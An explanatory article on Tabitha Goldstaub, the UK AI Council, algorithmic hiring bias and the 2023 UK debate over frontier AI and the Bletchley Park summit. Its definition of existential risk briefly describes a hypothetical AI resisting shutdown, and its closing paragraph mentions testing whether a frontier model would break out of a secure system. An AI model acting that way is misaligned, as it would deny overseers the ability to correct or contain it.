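# Tabitha Goldstaub on the risks and benefits of AI and the 2023 safety debate

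## Who is Tabitha Goldstaub, and what changed in British AI policy in 2023?

Tabitha Goldstaub is a British technology entrepreneur and author who chaired the AI Council, the independent expert committee that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence from 2019 to June 2023. In much of her public work, she has explained AI to people outside the field and argued about who should build and govern it. Her time as chair ended midway through 2023, a year in which ministers turned much of their attention to the most powerful AI models and the possibility that such models could one day cause a catastrophe.

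### Career before the Council

Before working in AI, Goldstaub co-founded Rightster, an online video distribution company that floated on the stock market in 2013 for £20.4 million, according to *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a profile that the agency Speakers Associates uses to market her as a speaker. She then co-founded CognitionX, which helped businesses learn about and use AI.

CognitionX became best known for CogX, a London festival about AI and other new technology. The first, in 2017, drew 1,500 delegates, and the second drew more than 6,500, with over 370 speakers. Speakers Associates says the festival gave her an unusually accurate view of how organisations adopt AI, but as her agency it has a reason to promote her. The attendance does show that she had a large platform in the technology industry by the time she began advising government.

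Her book, *How to Talk to Robots*, is a guide to AI for women and girls, and argues that AI systems take on the biases of the people who build them. HarperCollins published it in 2020, though some biographies date it to 2021. In the 2022 New Year Honours she became an MBE, a British state honour, for services to the AI sector.

### The AI Council

Sources disagree about whether the Council began in 2018 or 2019 because the government announced its chair almost a year before its members. In June 2018 the government named Goldstaub as the Council's chair and as its "AI Business Champion". The same announcement, preserved in Asians in Tech's *AI experts to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the computer scientist Wendy Hall a matching role for skills and made Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, an adviser. Ministers presented the Council's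 members in May 2019. Computer Weekly's *UK government boosts AI Council with new appointments* reported this and described the Council as launched the year before, but the UK government's *AI Council meeting minutes 21 June 2023* (2023) put its inception in 2019. Biographies that credit Goldstaub with five years as chair count from her appointment in 2018, although the committee existed only from 2019.

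The Council grew out of the AI Sector Deal, a package of public and private investment that the government agreed with the industry in 2018. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* counts 21 appointees, including Paul Clarke, the chief technology officer of the online grocer Ocado, and Adrian Smith, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Cardiff University's *Cardiff academic joins UK’s AI Council* (2019) adds Mark Walport, the head of the main public research funder, and Pete Burnap, a Cardiff professor of data science and cybersecurity. Data rights organisations also had places.

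The AI Council's brief put growth first. The UK government's 2019 press release, *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, gave the Council's purpose as helping to boost AI in the UK and promoting both its adoption and its ethical use. The government's *AI Council* page similarly describes the role as supporting the growth of AI, promoting its use in business and society, and encouraging experts to work on priority topics. The Council's chair therefore had a formal duty to promote the technology, which is relevant context for the chair's public statements about the benefits of AI.

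The AI Council had no power to make or enforce rules. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* define it as a "non-statutory expert committee of independent members", which means that no Act of Parliament created it or gave it duties. Ministers in two departments, one responsible for business and the other for digital policy, approved its framework. By contrast, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, can investigate and fine a company that misuses personal data to train an AI system. The Council could tell ministers that such misuse was a problem and propose a remedy, but ministers did not have to follow its advice.

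The Council's influence within those limits is hard to measure. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice dated 7 July 2023, says the Council advised on national security, defence, data ethics, skills and regulation. It credits the Council with a key role in the 2021 National AI Strategy and the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, and with telling the government early in the COVID-19 pandemic what AI start-ups urgently needed. But the notice was written to thank departing members, and such notices are generous. It does not identify any decision that ministers would have made differently without the Council.

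The Council's advice is also limited as evidence of its chair's views, because some twenty people from industry, universities and public bodies produced it together. A recommendation may have matched Goldstaub's own opinion or been a compromise she accepted, and it is possible to tell which only from her own words.

### Cambridge, Luminate and present roles

Goldstaub became executive director of Innovate Cambridge, which promotes science and technology businesses in and around the city, while she still chaired the Council. The Bennett School's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a University of Cambridge biography, lists both jobs as current. She was to unite local institutions behind a shared strategy for growth that would also benefit the wider population. UKTN's *Innovate Cambridge appoints new executive director* (2024) reports that Kathryn Chapman, a molecular bioscientist, succeeded her in August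 2024. By then more than 200 organisations had signed up as partners. Cambridge Enterprise's *Innovate Cambridge appoints Kathryn Chapman* credits Goldstaub's leadership with the success that secured three more years of funding.

She also joined the board of Luminate, a foundation within the philanthropic network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Its stated mission, according to Philea's *Luminate*, an entry in a directory of European foundations, is to give everyone, especially under-represented people, "the information, rights, and power to influence the decisions that affect their lives". In practice, much of its work concerns the conduct of large technology companies. When Luminate announced her appointment, its chief executive, Stephen King, said that she would help with the rules needed to stop generative AI, which produces text and images, from becoming "a turbo charger for hate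 and disinformation". His statement is stronger evidence of what the foundation wanted from her than of what she thought herself.

Luminate's announcement of that appointment is undated, but the best estimate is the second half of 2023. The 2022 date in circulation looks too early because the announcement calls her the *former* chair of the AI Council, which last met on 21 June 2023. She must also have joined after three other directors whom the announcement describes as recently named, because Alliance magazine's *Global leaders join Luminate board* listed the full board without her when they joined. A machine-written profile, me.sh's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, gives October 2023, which fits, but it is not reliable enough to settle the month. If the estimate is right, she did not sit on the board of a foundation that campaigns on technology policy while she was advising the government on the same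 subject.

As of 2026 she remains on Luminate's board and is a non-executive director of Innovate Cambridge, which she helps to oversee but does not run. Speakers Associates, which is taking bookings for 2027, lists both posts. Some Cambridge pages are partly out of date. *Tabitha Goldstaub*, from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), gives the non-executive post in its heading but her old executive post in the text below. Her own website, How To Talk To Robots, adds that she co-founded Lichen AI, which works on "requirements capture", or finding out what a software product has to do, and on evaluating products after their release. Intro's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, on a site that sells video calls with experts, also lists her as a board member of The Cambridge Pledge, a local scheme meant to spread the gains from innovation to the general public, and reports that she is turning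 her book into a reality television show.

### The terms of the debate

Existential risk, one of three terms that recur in the British argument of 2023, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. For example, an AI system might become far more capable than the people in charge of it, pursue a goal they did not intend, and resist every attempt to switch it off. Nothing like this has happened, and the people who worry about it base their argument on where the technology seems to be heading.

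Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do or can do. If an employer trains a program to sort job applications using records of past hiring, and most of the people hired were men, the program may learn to mark women down. This is an example of algorithmic bias, which means systematically unfair results for some groups, often learned by a system from its training data. Misinformation and lost jobs are also present harms.

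Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of the chatbot ChatGPT. Frontier models are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

Frontier AI and existential risk are different subjects, though people often spoke of them as one in 2023. A frontier model can do harm today by writing convincing false news stories, and much algorithmic bias comes from modest systems well short of the frontier, such as the hiring program above. A policy aimed at frontier models will therefore address some present harms and miss many others, whatever it does about extinction.

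### British AI policy in 2023

The year's first large step had little to do with extinction. On 29 March the government published its AI regulation white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI law for the time being and no new regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five common principles, each within its own field:

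- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Under this plan, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would still answer to the financial regulator, which would work out what fairness required in lending. The government expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but preferred to start without one. Ministers also promised in the white paper to review the role of the AI Council.

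The approach suits a system with one purpose better than it suits a foundation model. Companies can build a foundation model into products for medicine, finance and schools at once, so no single regulator is responsible for the model itself.

In April ministers committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the safety of these models and build British expertise in them. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had become a government adviser alongside Goldstaub in 2018. The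 statement offered no argument and proposed no policy. It carried weight because the people warning that AI might end human life included some who were building the most advanced systems.

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* set out terms quite unlike those of the AI Council. Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. The Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it too could make decisions quickly on delegated authority. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models for safety research. Because Hogarth had invested in the industry, he agreed to sell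 personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Neither the Council nor the Taskforce regulated anyone, but only the Taskforce had its own money and a way to examine the technology directly.

Hogarth called AI safety a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated", but the word "extinction" does not appear in the announcement. The promised research is on "safety" and the risks surrounding AI, phrases that could cover a biased or unreliable system as well as an uncontrollable one. Almost as much of the announcement is about economic opportunity. Three days later, the AI Council met for the last time.

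The government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site. Ministers chose to focus on frontier AI, and critics complained that this left too little room for present harms. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not legally binding. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and agreed to work together on identifying the risks and to meet again. The declaration also listed bias and privacy among the problems that governments had to address.

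The government renamed Hogarth's taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and made it a permanent AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, and it still tests advanced models for the British state.

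## What benefits and harms does she see in AI?

Goldstaub's longest-standing worry about AI is that it will repeat and strengthen prejudice, above all against women. In May 2017 she said in the Guardian article *Sexist robots can be stopped by women who work in AI* that "the biases that already exist in society will be exacerbated or reinforced". In an Evening Standard interview from about the same time, she compared AI to a child that learns from what it hears. She said people can't be surprised when AI becomes racist and sexist if they train it on racist and sexist information.

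She applied the argument to hiring in an interview with everywoman (2022), a network for women in business. The interview may have taken place well before its 2022 date. She argued that if developers give a machine data in which women seem worse than men at certain jobs, the machine will treat women as worse at those jobs. Her example was Google showing different job adverts to men and women.

### How a hiring program learns bias

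For example, suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, and the two groups were equally qualified. Managers hired 200 of the men (25%) and 20 of the women (10%). A developer labels each application "hired" or "rejected" and feeds the records to a learning program, which adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The program can learn only whom the managers chose, because it has no information about who would have done the job well.

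The developer, hoping to be fair, deletes the column that gives each applicant's sex. But suppose that 100 of the women, and none of the men, mentioned playing for a women's sports team, and that managers hired 10% of those women, compared with about 23% of the other 900 applicants. The program will then tend to mark down a new applicant who mentions a women's team, even though it has no record of anyone's sex. If the company interviews only people whose predicted chance is above 20%, she may miss an interview that an equally good man gets. If the company later retrains the program on decisions like these, the bias can sustain itself.

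The program favors men because managers hired them at a higher rate, not because there were few women. If managers had also hired 25% of the women, men would still have made up 80% of the people hired, but nothing in the records would have led the program to favor them.

Goldstaub is right that the program, like a child, learns from people. But the comparison is misleading about where the prejudice lies, because nobody in this example said anything sexist to the program, and deleting offensive material from its data would have changed nothing. It also understates the developer's responsibility. Parents control only part of what a child hears, but a developer chooses the data, decides what the program should predict, and can test it before anyone uses it.

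### Do current models still favour men?

Goldstaub also thinks AI could make hiring fairer. She told everywoman that a screening system would not reward someone for going to a good school or penalise someone for coming from a "rough" area, and that machine learning could be "a great leveller". This was on the condition that developers build the systems without bias, which is hard to do.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models for bias in hiring. They showed each model pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States and asked whether each applicant should get a first phone interview. In the test of racial bias, the two applicants differed only in name. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured typically White names over typically Black ones by 2.12 percentage points. In a similar test, it favoured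 men over women by 1.92 points. An earlier experiment with real American employers found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White names, so this model did roughly what Goldstaub had predicted in 2017.

By contrast, every model from 2024 onwards showed either no clear racial gap or a preference for Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to behave acceptably, and then got closer to neutral, but their experiment did not test this. If they are right, Goldstaub's account is incomplete, because developers can change or even reverse a bias that a model first picked up from its data.

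Women can still lose out in other ways. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models that anyone can download and run. When job adverts used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and assertiveness, the models gave women lower scores. That experiment stated each candidate's demographic group, whereas Gao and colleagues relied on names, which may partly explain why the results differ. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were generally more willing to hire women but tended to suggest lower pay for them. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help.

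All three experiments used general-purpose models rather than the commercial screening software that employers buy. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### *How to Talk to Robots*

Goldstaub's book grew out of a talk she gave to a group of creative women at Riposte magazine. In *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, an interview from about 2021, she told Metcalf that she became tearful when she realised none of the women knew AI was "coming after their jobs". According to Brummell's *Future force* (2021), a publicity director from HarperCollins was in the audience and persuaded her to write the book.

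In *How To Talk To Robots*, Goldstaub argues that women should learn about AI because they already live with it and have too little say in it. The publisher's summary gives social media feeds, online job applications and apps for seeing a doctor as examples. Sayej (2021), in *6 Key Takeaways From the Book That Empowers Women in AI*, quotes her complaint that decisions about AI are "being made in rooms mainly filled with white men", who bring too narrow a range of experience. Goldstaub wants her readers to teach themselves about AI, and she uses history to argue that women without formal training can master a new technology. Jean Bartik and Betty Snyder taught themselves to operate ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the NASA mathematician Dorothy Vaughan taught herself to use computers.

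Most of the benefits she names are in health, education and climate. In the book, she describes software that helps radiologists find breast cancer sooner, and a chatbot that advises people in abusive relationships in South Africa. She also imagines a machine that marks tests to give teachers more time to plan lessons. In Marie Claire's *What this trailblazing tech entrepreneur wants you to know about AI*, an interview from about February 2021, she adds managing energy demand, tracking forest fires and doing work too dangerous for people, such as shutting down a leaking nuclear reactor. She has dyslexia, and says AI tools help her every day with spelling and grammar.

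These are mostly examples of what AI is meant to do, and she offers few measured results. Her timing could also be optimistic. In early 2017 she thought fully autonomous cars might become a reality that year. But she tends to attach a condition to AI's promise. She told Marie Claire that the rewards are "endless" if people govern and develop AI ethically. SheCanCode, a site for women in technology, quotes an earlier version of this view, probably from 2017, in which she paired AI's "tremendous opportunity" to raise productivity with an "urgent need" to set out the ethical issues.

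Some of her remedies are for individuals: she tells beginners to practise with Siri or Alexa, join a local group and learn their rights over their data. She told Metcalf that people have "a legal right to an explanation" and a right to know what platforms such as Facebook hold on them. The right to see one's own data is well established in British law, but the right to an explanation is narrower than she suggests. It mainly covers important decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, and lawyers disagree about how much a company must reveal.

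Her other remedy is to change who builds AI. She told Marie Claire that companies should hire diverse people at every level of their engineering teams, and that AI also needs artists, historians and philosophers. In March 2021 she told Fearn, in *Tabitha Goldstaub Is On Mission To Find*, that women who love art could become designers and those who like English could help write chatbots. A more varied team might well have asked why the hiring program marked down women's sports teams. But that team would still have had the same records to work with, so the company would also need to test the program.

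### Jobs, skills and education

Goldstaub sounded calmer about jobs in 2017 than in 2021. In a February 2017 interview with EU-Startups, she said a common view at recent conferences was that AI would replace certain jobs but would mainly help people do more. She cited senior figures at Baidu, IBM and Microsoft, all of which sell AI. In 2021 she told Brummell that "jobs are going to be very different very soon" and that women were especially exposed.

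The two statistics she used for this both put women at greater risk than men, but by very different amounts. She told Marie Claire that women faced an 11% risk of losing their jobs, against 9% for men. Brummell says the book began with a different figure, that women made up 70% of the 1.5 million people in England whose jobs were at risk from AI. With equal numbers of men and women in work, risks of 11% and 9% would make women about 55% of those affected. The two figures must come from different estimates, and neither interview names its source.

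Goldstaub advises working with the technology and developing skills that machines lack. She told everywoman that automation would make communication, problem-solving and critical thinking more valuable, and called these "human skills women are naturally inclined towards". That description is odd coming from her, because she told Brummell that society steers girls away from technology starting in childhood, and her case against biased hiring depends on not assuming that men and women are naturally suited to different work.

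Call centres are one place to check her warning about jobs, because chatbots can do some of the work. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in May that American companies were still hiring cheap labour abroad and that overseas call centre employment was rising fast. This is some evidence against a rapid collapse in call centre work. But companies could still be cutting these jobs at home, and the overall trend does not show whether women have fared worse than men.

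Goldstaub has wanted schools both to use AI in teaching and to teach students about it. She told EU-Startups that schools should stop "teaching to the test", and that AI could give each student individual lessons and assess them continuously. Later she pressed for AI in the curriculum. "Forget learning about the Tudors!" she told Metcalf, arguing that children needed to learn to think and apply their knowledge. In November 2021 she chaired a panel on AI education for the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, with the technology minister Chris Philp among the speakers. In her write-up, *How do we develop AI education in schools?*, she noted that AI was not in the national computing curriculum, so even students who chose computer science did much of their learning about it elsewhere. When a student suggested adding young people to the AI Council, Goldstaub promised to look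 into it "right away".

### Misinformation

Goldstaub's one clear remark about misinformation in these interviews came in 2017, when she told EU-Startups that she was excited by Factmata, a British company that used machine learning to check facts. She presented AI as a remedy for fake news and is not known to have discussed it as a cause.

By 2026 chatbots were themselves giving out false information. Shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. Chatbots were recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could sway voters. They were also getting facts about voting wrong. These errors are a problem for Goldstaub's advice to get used to talking to AI, because someone comfortable asking a chatbot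 where to vote may not think to check the answer.

### The AI Council's Roadmap

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, covers many of the same subjects but is collective advice from the Council and more than 100 other experts. It makes 16 recommendations to help the government write a national AI strategy, and calls for investment that would grow for a decade or more.

The Council wanted a ten-year skills programme of fellowships, doctorates, master's courses and apprenticeships. It thought demand justified five to ten times as many places as a 2017 government review had proposed. It also wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, and proposed an online academy for teachers and adults. It proposed teaching AI both as a subject of its own and through other subjects, including history.

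It recommended that the government measure the diversity of the AI workforce and use the results to decide where to spend money. Goldstaub had urged companies to hire more widely, and the measurements would show whether they were doing so.

The chapter on data and public trust combines two aims that can conflict. The Council wanted companies and researchers to have easier access to data, including public sector data, because AI systems depend on it. It also warned that the public did not trust how organisations used data, and that automating public services put the rights of the poorest people especially at risk. To deal with this, it suggested a Public Interest Data Bill with three parts:

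- clear information about automated decisions
- a right for the public to give meaningful input
- the power to enforce sanctions

The Council also called for organisations to disclose what their algorithms are for and what data they were trained on, and to examine their effects. In the invented hiring example, the employer would disclose that the program had learned from the managers' past choices and check how often it rejected women. A rejected applicant could not find out either fact by learning more about AI.

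Ministers published a National AI Strategy later in 2021.

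## What did she say about existential risk, frontier AI regulation and the Bletchley Park summit?

Goldstaub is not known to have spoken or written publicly about extinction risk, the regulation of frontier models or the Bletchley Park summit, either in 2023 or since. However, she was one of more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners who signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". They sent it on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* listed her among the notable signatories but did not quote her.

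Six months earlier she had chaired a meeting at which the AI Council backed the government's new work on foundation models. The minutes of that meeting and the next, which was the Council's last, attribute almost every opinion to "members", so they show what the committee advised but are only weak evidence of her own views.

### The Council's last two meetings

Twelve of the Council's twenty members, including Goldstaub, met online on 26 April 2023. The official in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce briefed them on its development and its initial £100 million of funding. According to the AI Council (2023) minutes, members offered the Taskforce their support and welcomed further contact with it. Ministers wanted the Taskforce both to study safety and to build British expertise, so a member could have supported it without worrying about extinction.

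Members spent more of the meeting on the AI regulation white paper, which ministers had published four weeks before. They called public trust "a key lever". The Council had similarly warned in its 2021 Roadmap that the public did not trust how organisations used data. Members also wanted the new framework to have "granularity and scalability", which presumably meant that the rules should be specific enough to guide, say, a bank using AI to decide on loans, but still work as the number of uses grew.

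Officials then asked how the government should assess risks that cut across industries, spot new ones early, and check whether the framework was working. Goldstaub agreed to bring together a smaller group of members to discuss these tasks, which matter most for systems like foundation models that no single regulator covers. The minutes of the two meetings otherwise mention her only for formalities, such as welcoming and thanking people and noting in June that the Council would not meet as a group again.

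The Council met again on 21 June, three weeks after the extinction statement and three days after Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce. Officials asked members whether regulators could carry out the white paper's plan. According to the June minutes (AI Council, 2023), members had more confidence in some regulators than in others, and thought regulators would have to change their tools and working culture to keep pace with AI. Members wanted the discussion of new risks to include the government's own use of AI. They also raised risks to democratic processes, and said the public should take part in that discussion. Another idea was that companies could take on responsibilities for AI like those they have for sustainability.

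Members next discussed where Britain should concentrate its AI safety research. They suggested connecting researchers from different disciplines, focusing on outcomes, improving public understanding of AI, and setting out its risks and opportunities together. They also thought Britain should try to influence AI technologies before companies finished and released them.

That last suggestion went further than the white paper, under which regulators would mostly oversee how AI was used. A financial regulator could step in once a bank's lending model treated customers unfairly, but it would have little say over how a developer had built the underlying foundation model. Acting before release means testing the model or persuading the developer to change it. The Taskforce could try this because AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. But members made the suggestion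 while discussing research, and the minutes do not record anyone calling for a law or a licence.

Neither set of minutes contains the words "extinction" or "existential". Members may still have discussed the subject, since each set covers at least an hour and a half of conversation in two or three pages. The minutes do show that the Council's discussion of safety that spring included the conduct of government and the health of democracy.

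### Why did the Council close?

The UK government said it was closing the Council because its members' terms were ending. The terms of reference limited each appointment to three years. Ministers had also promised to review the Council's role in the March white paper, published a few weeks before they announced the Taskforce.

The reason is true, but it doesn't explain the timing. Paul Clarke and Pete Burnap both joined in 2019 and attended the last meeting four years later, so ministers were evidently willing to keep members for longer than three years. They could have renewed appointments or made new ones in 2023, but chose not to.

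The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created earlier that year, planned to replace the Council with a larger pool of expert advisers. Officials would consult them when questions came up about AI or any other technology, and the Council's members were invited to join. At the June meeting, members asked that the new advisers respond quickly, look ahead and challenge the department, and that they include people of different backgrounds and opinions.

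The Council's closure may reflect a move from broad advice to frontier safety. Ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million and a direct line to the Prime Minister in the same months that they wound up the Council. In early September, Computer Weekly reported, the government also quietly disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a public body whose work had included algorithmic bias. The government had therefore closed two committees that advised on AI's wider effects shortly before a summit on frontier AI.

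However, the pool of advisers had a wider remit than the Council, and the government said it would "complement" the Taskforce. No known document shows that ministers closed the Council to make room for work on extinction or because they disliked its advice. The evidence better supports the conclusion that frontier safety gained staff, money and access to models while broader advice became less formal. That change matters because a standing committee can publish a joint plan that nobody asked for, as the Council did with its Roadmap, while advisers whom officials consult one question at a time would find this much harder.

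### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Three organisations coordinated the open letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international union federations also signed. The organisers' press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), mentioned "individuals associated to the AI Council" without naming them. One was Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on the Council with Goldstaub. He had also been interim chair of the advisory board that the government disbanded in September.

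Much of the letter is about who was invited. The signatories said ministers had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, while large technology companies helped shape the rules for their own products. They wanted these communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

They also objected to the agenda, calling the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They pointed to harms that people were already suffering, such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. They also listed surveillance using faces and other physical features, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out as a few companies gained power.

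Goldstaub had made related complaints for years. The letter's examples of dismissal and lending resemble her warnings about biased hiring, and its demand for inclusion resembles her objection to white men making most of the decisions about AI. She probably agreed with its main message, but people often sign a joint letter without endorsing every phrase, and she may have cared more about who was invited than about the agenda. The organisers also sent out angrier comments with the letter, such as the complaint by the TUC's Kate Bell about "tech bros and politicians", but these are the views of the people who made them and not necessarily Goldstaub's.

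The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which assumes there are such risks. They did not deny that AI could one day cause a catastrophe, or oppose tests or legal limits for frontier models, so someone could sign the letter and also want strict rules for the most powerful systems.

### Other statements from 2023

Goldstaub's name is not on an October 2024 copy of the signatory list for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence warning about extinction, but the copy may be incomplete. If she never signed, she may have disagreed, disliked the wording or not been asked. It is unclear whether she signed the pause letter of March 2023, which called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

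Two other members of the Council did sign the extinction statement: Marc Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Hogarth signed it too. The Council therefore included both people who signed the statement and people who later protested about the summit's focus on such risks, which is one more reason not to treat its minutes as a guide to any one member's opinion.

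The foundation Luminate probably announced in the same few months that Goldstaub had joined its board. The announcement does not mention extinction or frontier AI. Luminate's chief executive, Stephen King, wanted her help with "platform accountability", meaning pressure on social media and other large technology companies to put society's interests before profit, and with stopping generative AI from spreading hate and disinformation. She had already worked with Martin Tisné of Luminate, who sat on the AI Council and attended its last two meetings.

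### The argument over the summit

Sunak had defended the summit's focus in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be very serious if it materialised. He argued that only the companies building AI were testing its safety at the time. He wanted the government to be able to test models itself, and countries to agree on what the risks were. His argument rests on the size of the possible harm and doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely.

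Hogarth was similarly cautious on the summit's first day. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, he said that people in the room held a wide range of beliefs about the risks, and that nobody knew whether the next jumps in computing power would produce new abilities or new harms. He saw this uncertainty as a reason to investigate, and he worried that AI would advance faster than society's ability to protect itself.

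Some critics thought discussion of existential risk was a distraction. Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, told a separate forum the day before the summit that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped companies evade responsibility for their products. She described a model that had written a scientific paper on the health benefits of eating crushed glass, with nutritional information. Her audits had found that hateful and aggressive content increased when developers used larger datasets, contrary to a common assumption that good and bad material would balance out.

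Birhane's examples show that AI companies were releasing unreliable products, and her audits are evidence against the idea that larger datasets would fix the problem. Neither shows that catastrophic risk is imaginary. A company may well find it convenient to discuss distant dangers instead of present ones, but its motives don't determine whether the distant dangers are real. Many signatories of the extinction statement were university researchers with no AI product to protect.

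Brent Mittelstadt, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised an objection that is harder to answer because it holds even if extinction risk is real. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), he said ministers were in effect ignoring excellent research on AI ethics and regulation. Researchers already knew about many of the harms and had developed ways to address them, so he asked why governments were so reluctant to pass binding rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* made a similar case, pointing to systems that already influenced workers' pay and decided who received benefits.

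Sunak argued that the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This argument is somewhat persuasive for frontier models, whose abilities were changing quickly and often surprised their developers. It is much weaker for hiring programs, because regulators already understood in 2023 how these could learn to discriminate. It also did little to reassure people who took the risk of extinction seriously, since the countries at the summit agreed to no binding limits on frontier models either.

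The summit's defenders had a better case on diplomacy. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who studies how public organisations are run, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the alternative was no event at all, rather than a better one. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* credited the summit with moving the world forward on AI safety, and blamed some of the cynicism on the British government's poor reputation. Russ Shaw, who runs the industry network London Tech Advocates, told Computer Weekly that people should not underestimate how hard it was to get such different governments into one room. He also welcomed the focus on the future, because he thought governments tended to concentrate too much on the present.

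The summit also had practical results: the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and the British government commissioned an international report on the science of frontier AI. A narrower agenda may have made it easier for China and the United States to sign the same declaration. But inviting more trade unions would probably not have driven either country away, and the arguments for a separate forum on frontier risk do not justify leaving out the people whom AI already affected.

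Some supporters accepted that criticism. Shaw and Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that they wanted unions and other groups to take part in future. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events held in London and around the country that autumn, brought industry, academics and civil society together to discuss AI beyond frontier safety. It gave more people a chance to speak, but not in the negotiations between governments.

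The two sides were closest on testing. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy expert at Stanford University, chaired a summit discussion on the risks of bringing frontier models into society. She reported that governments needed better technical tests, that these should cover effects on society, and that testers should consider how people actually used the systems. Testers who worked this way could check the same model for both bias and dangerous abilities.

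This gives some support to the letter's claim that work on present harms would prepare governments for future ones. Hiring programs and frontier models both need independent testers with enough access to examine them, and somebody with the power to act on the findings. But an auditor can look for bias in a hiring program by comparing its treatment of men and women, while testing whether a frontier model would break out of a secure computer system requires letting it try and making sure it cannot succeed.
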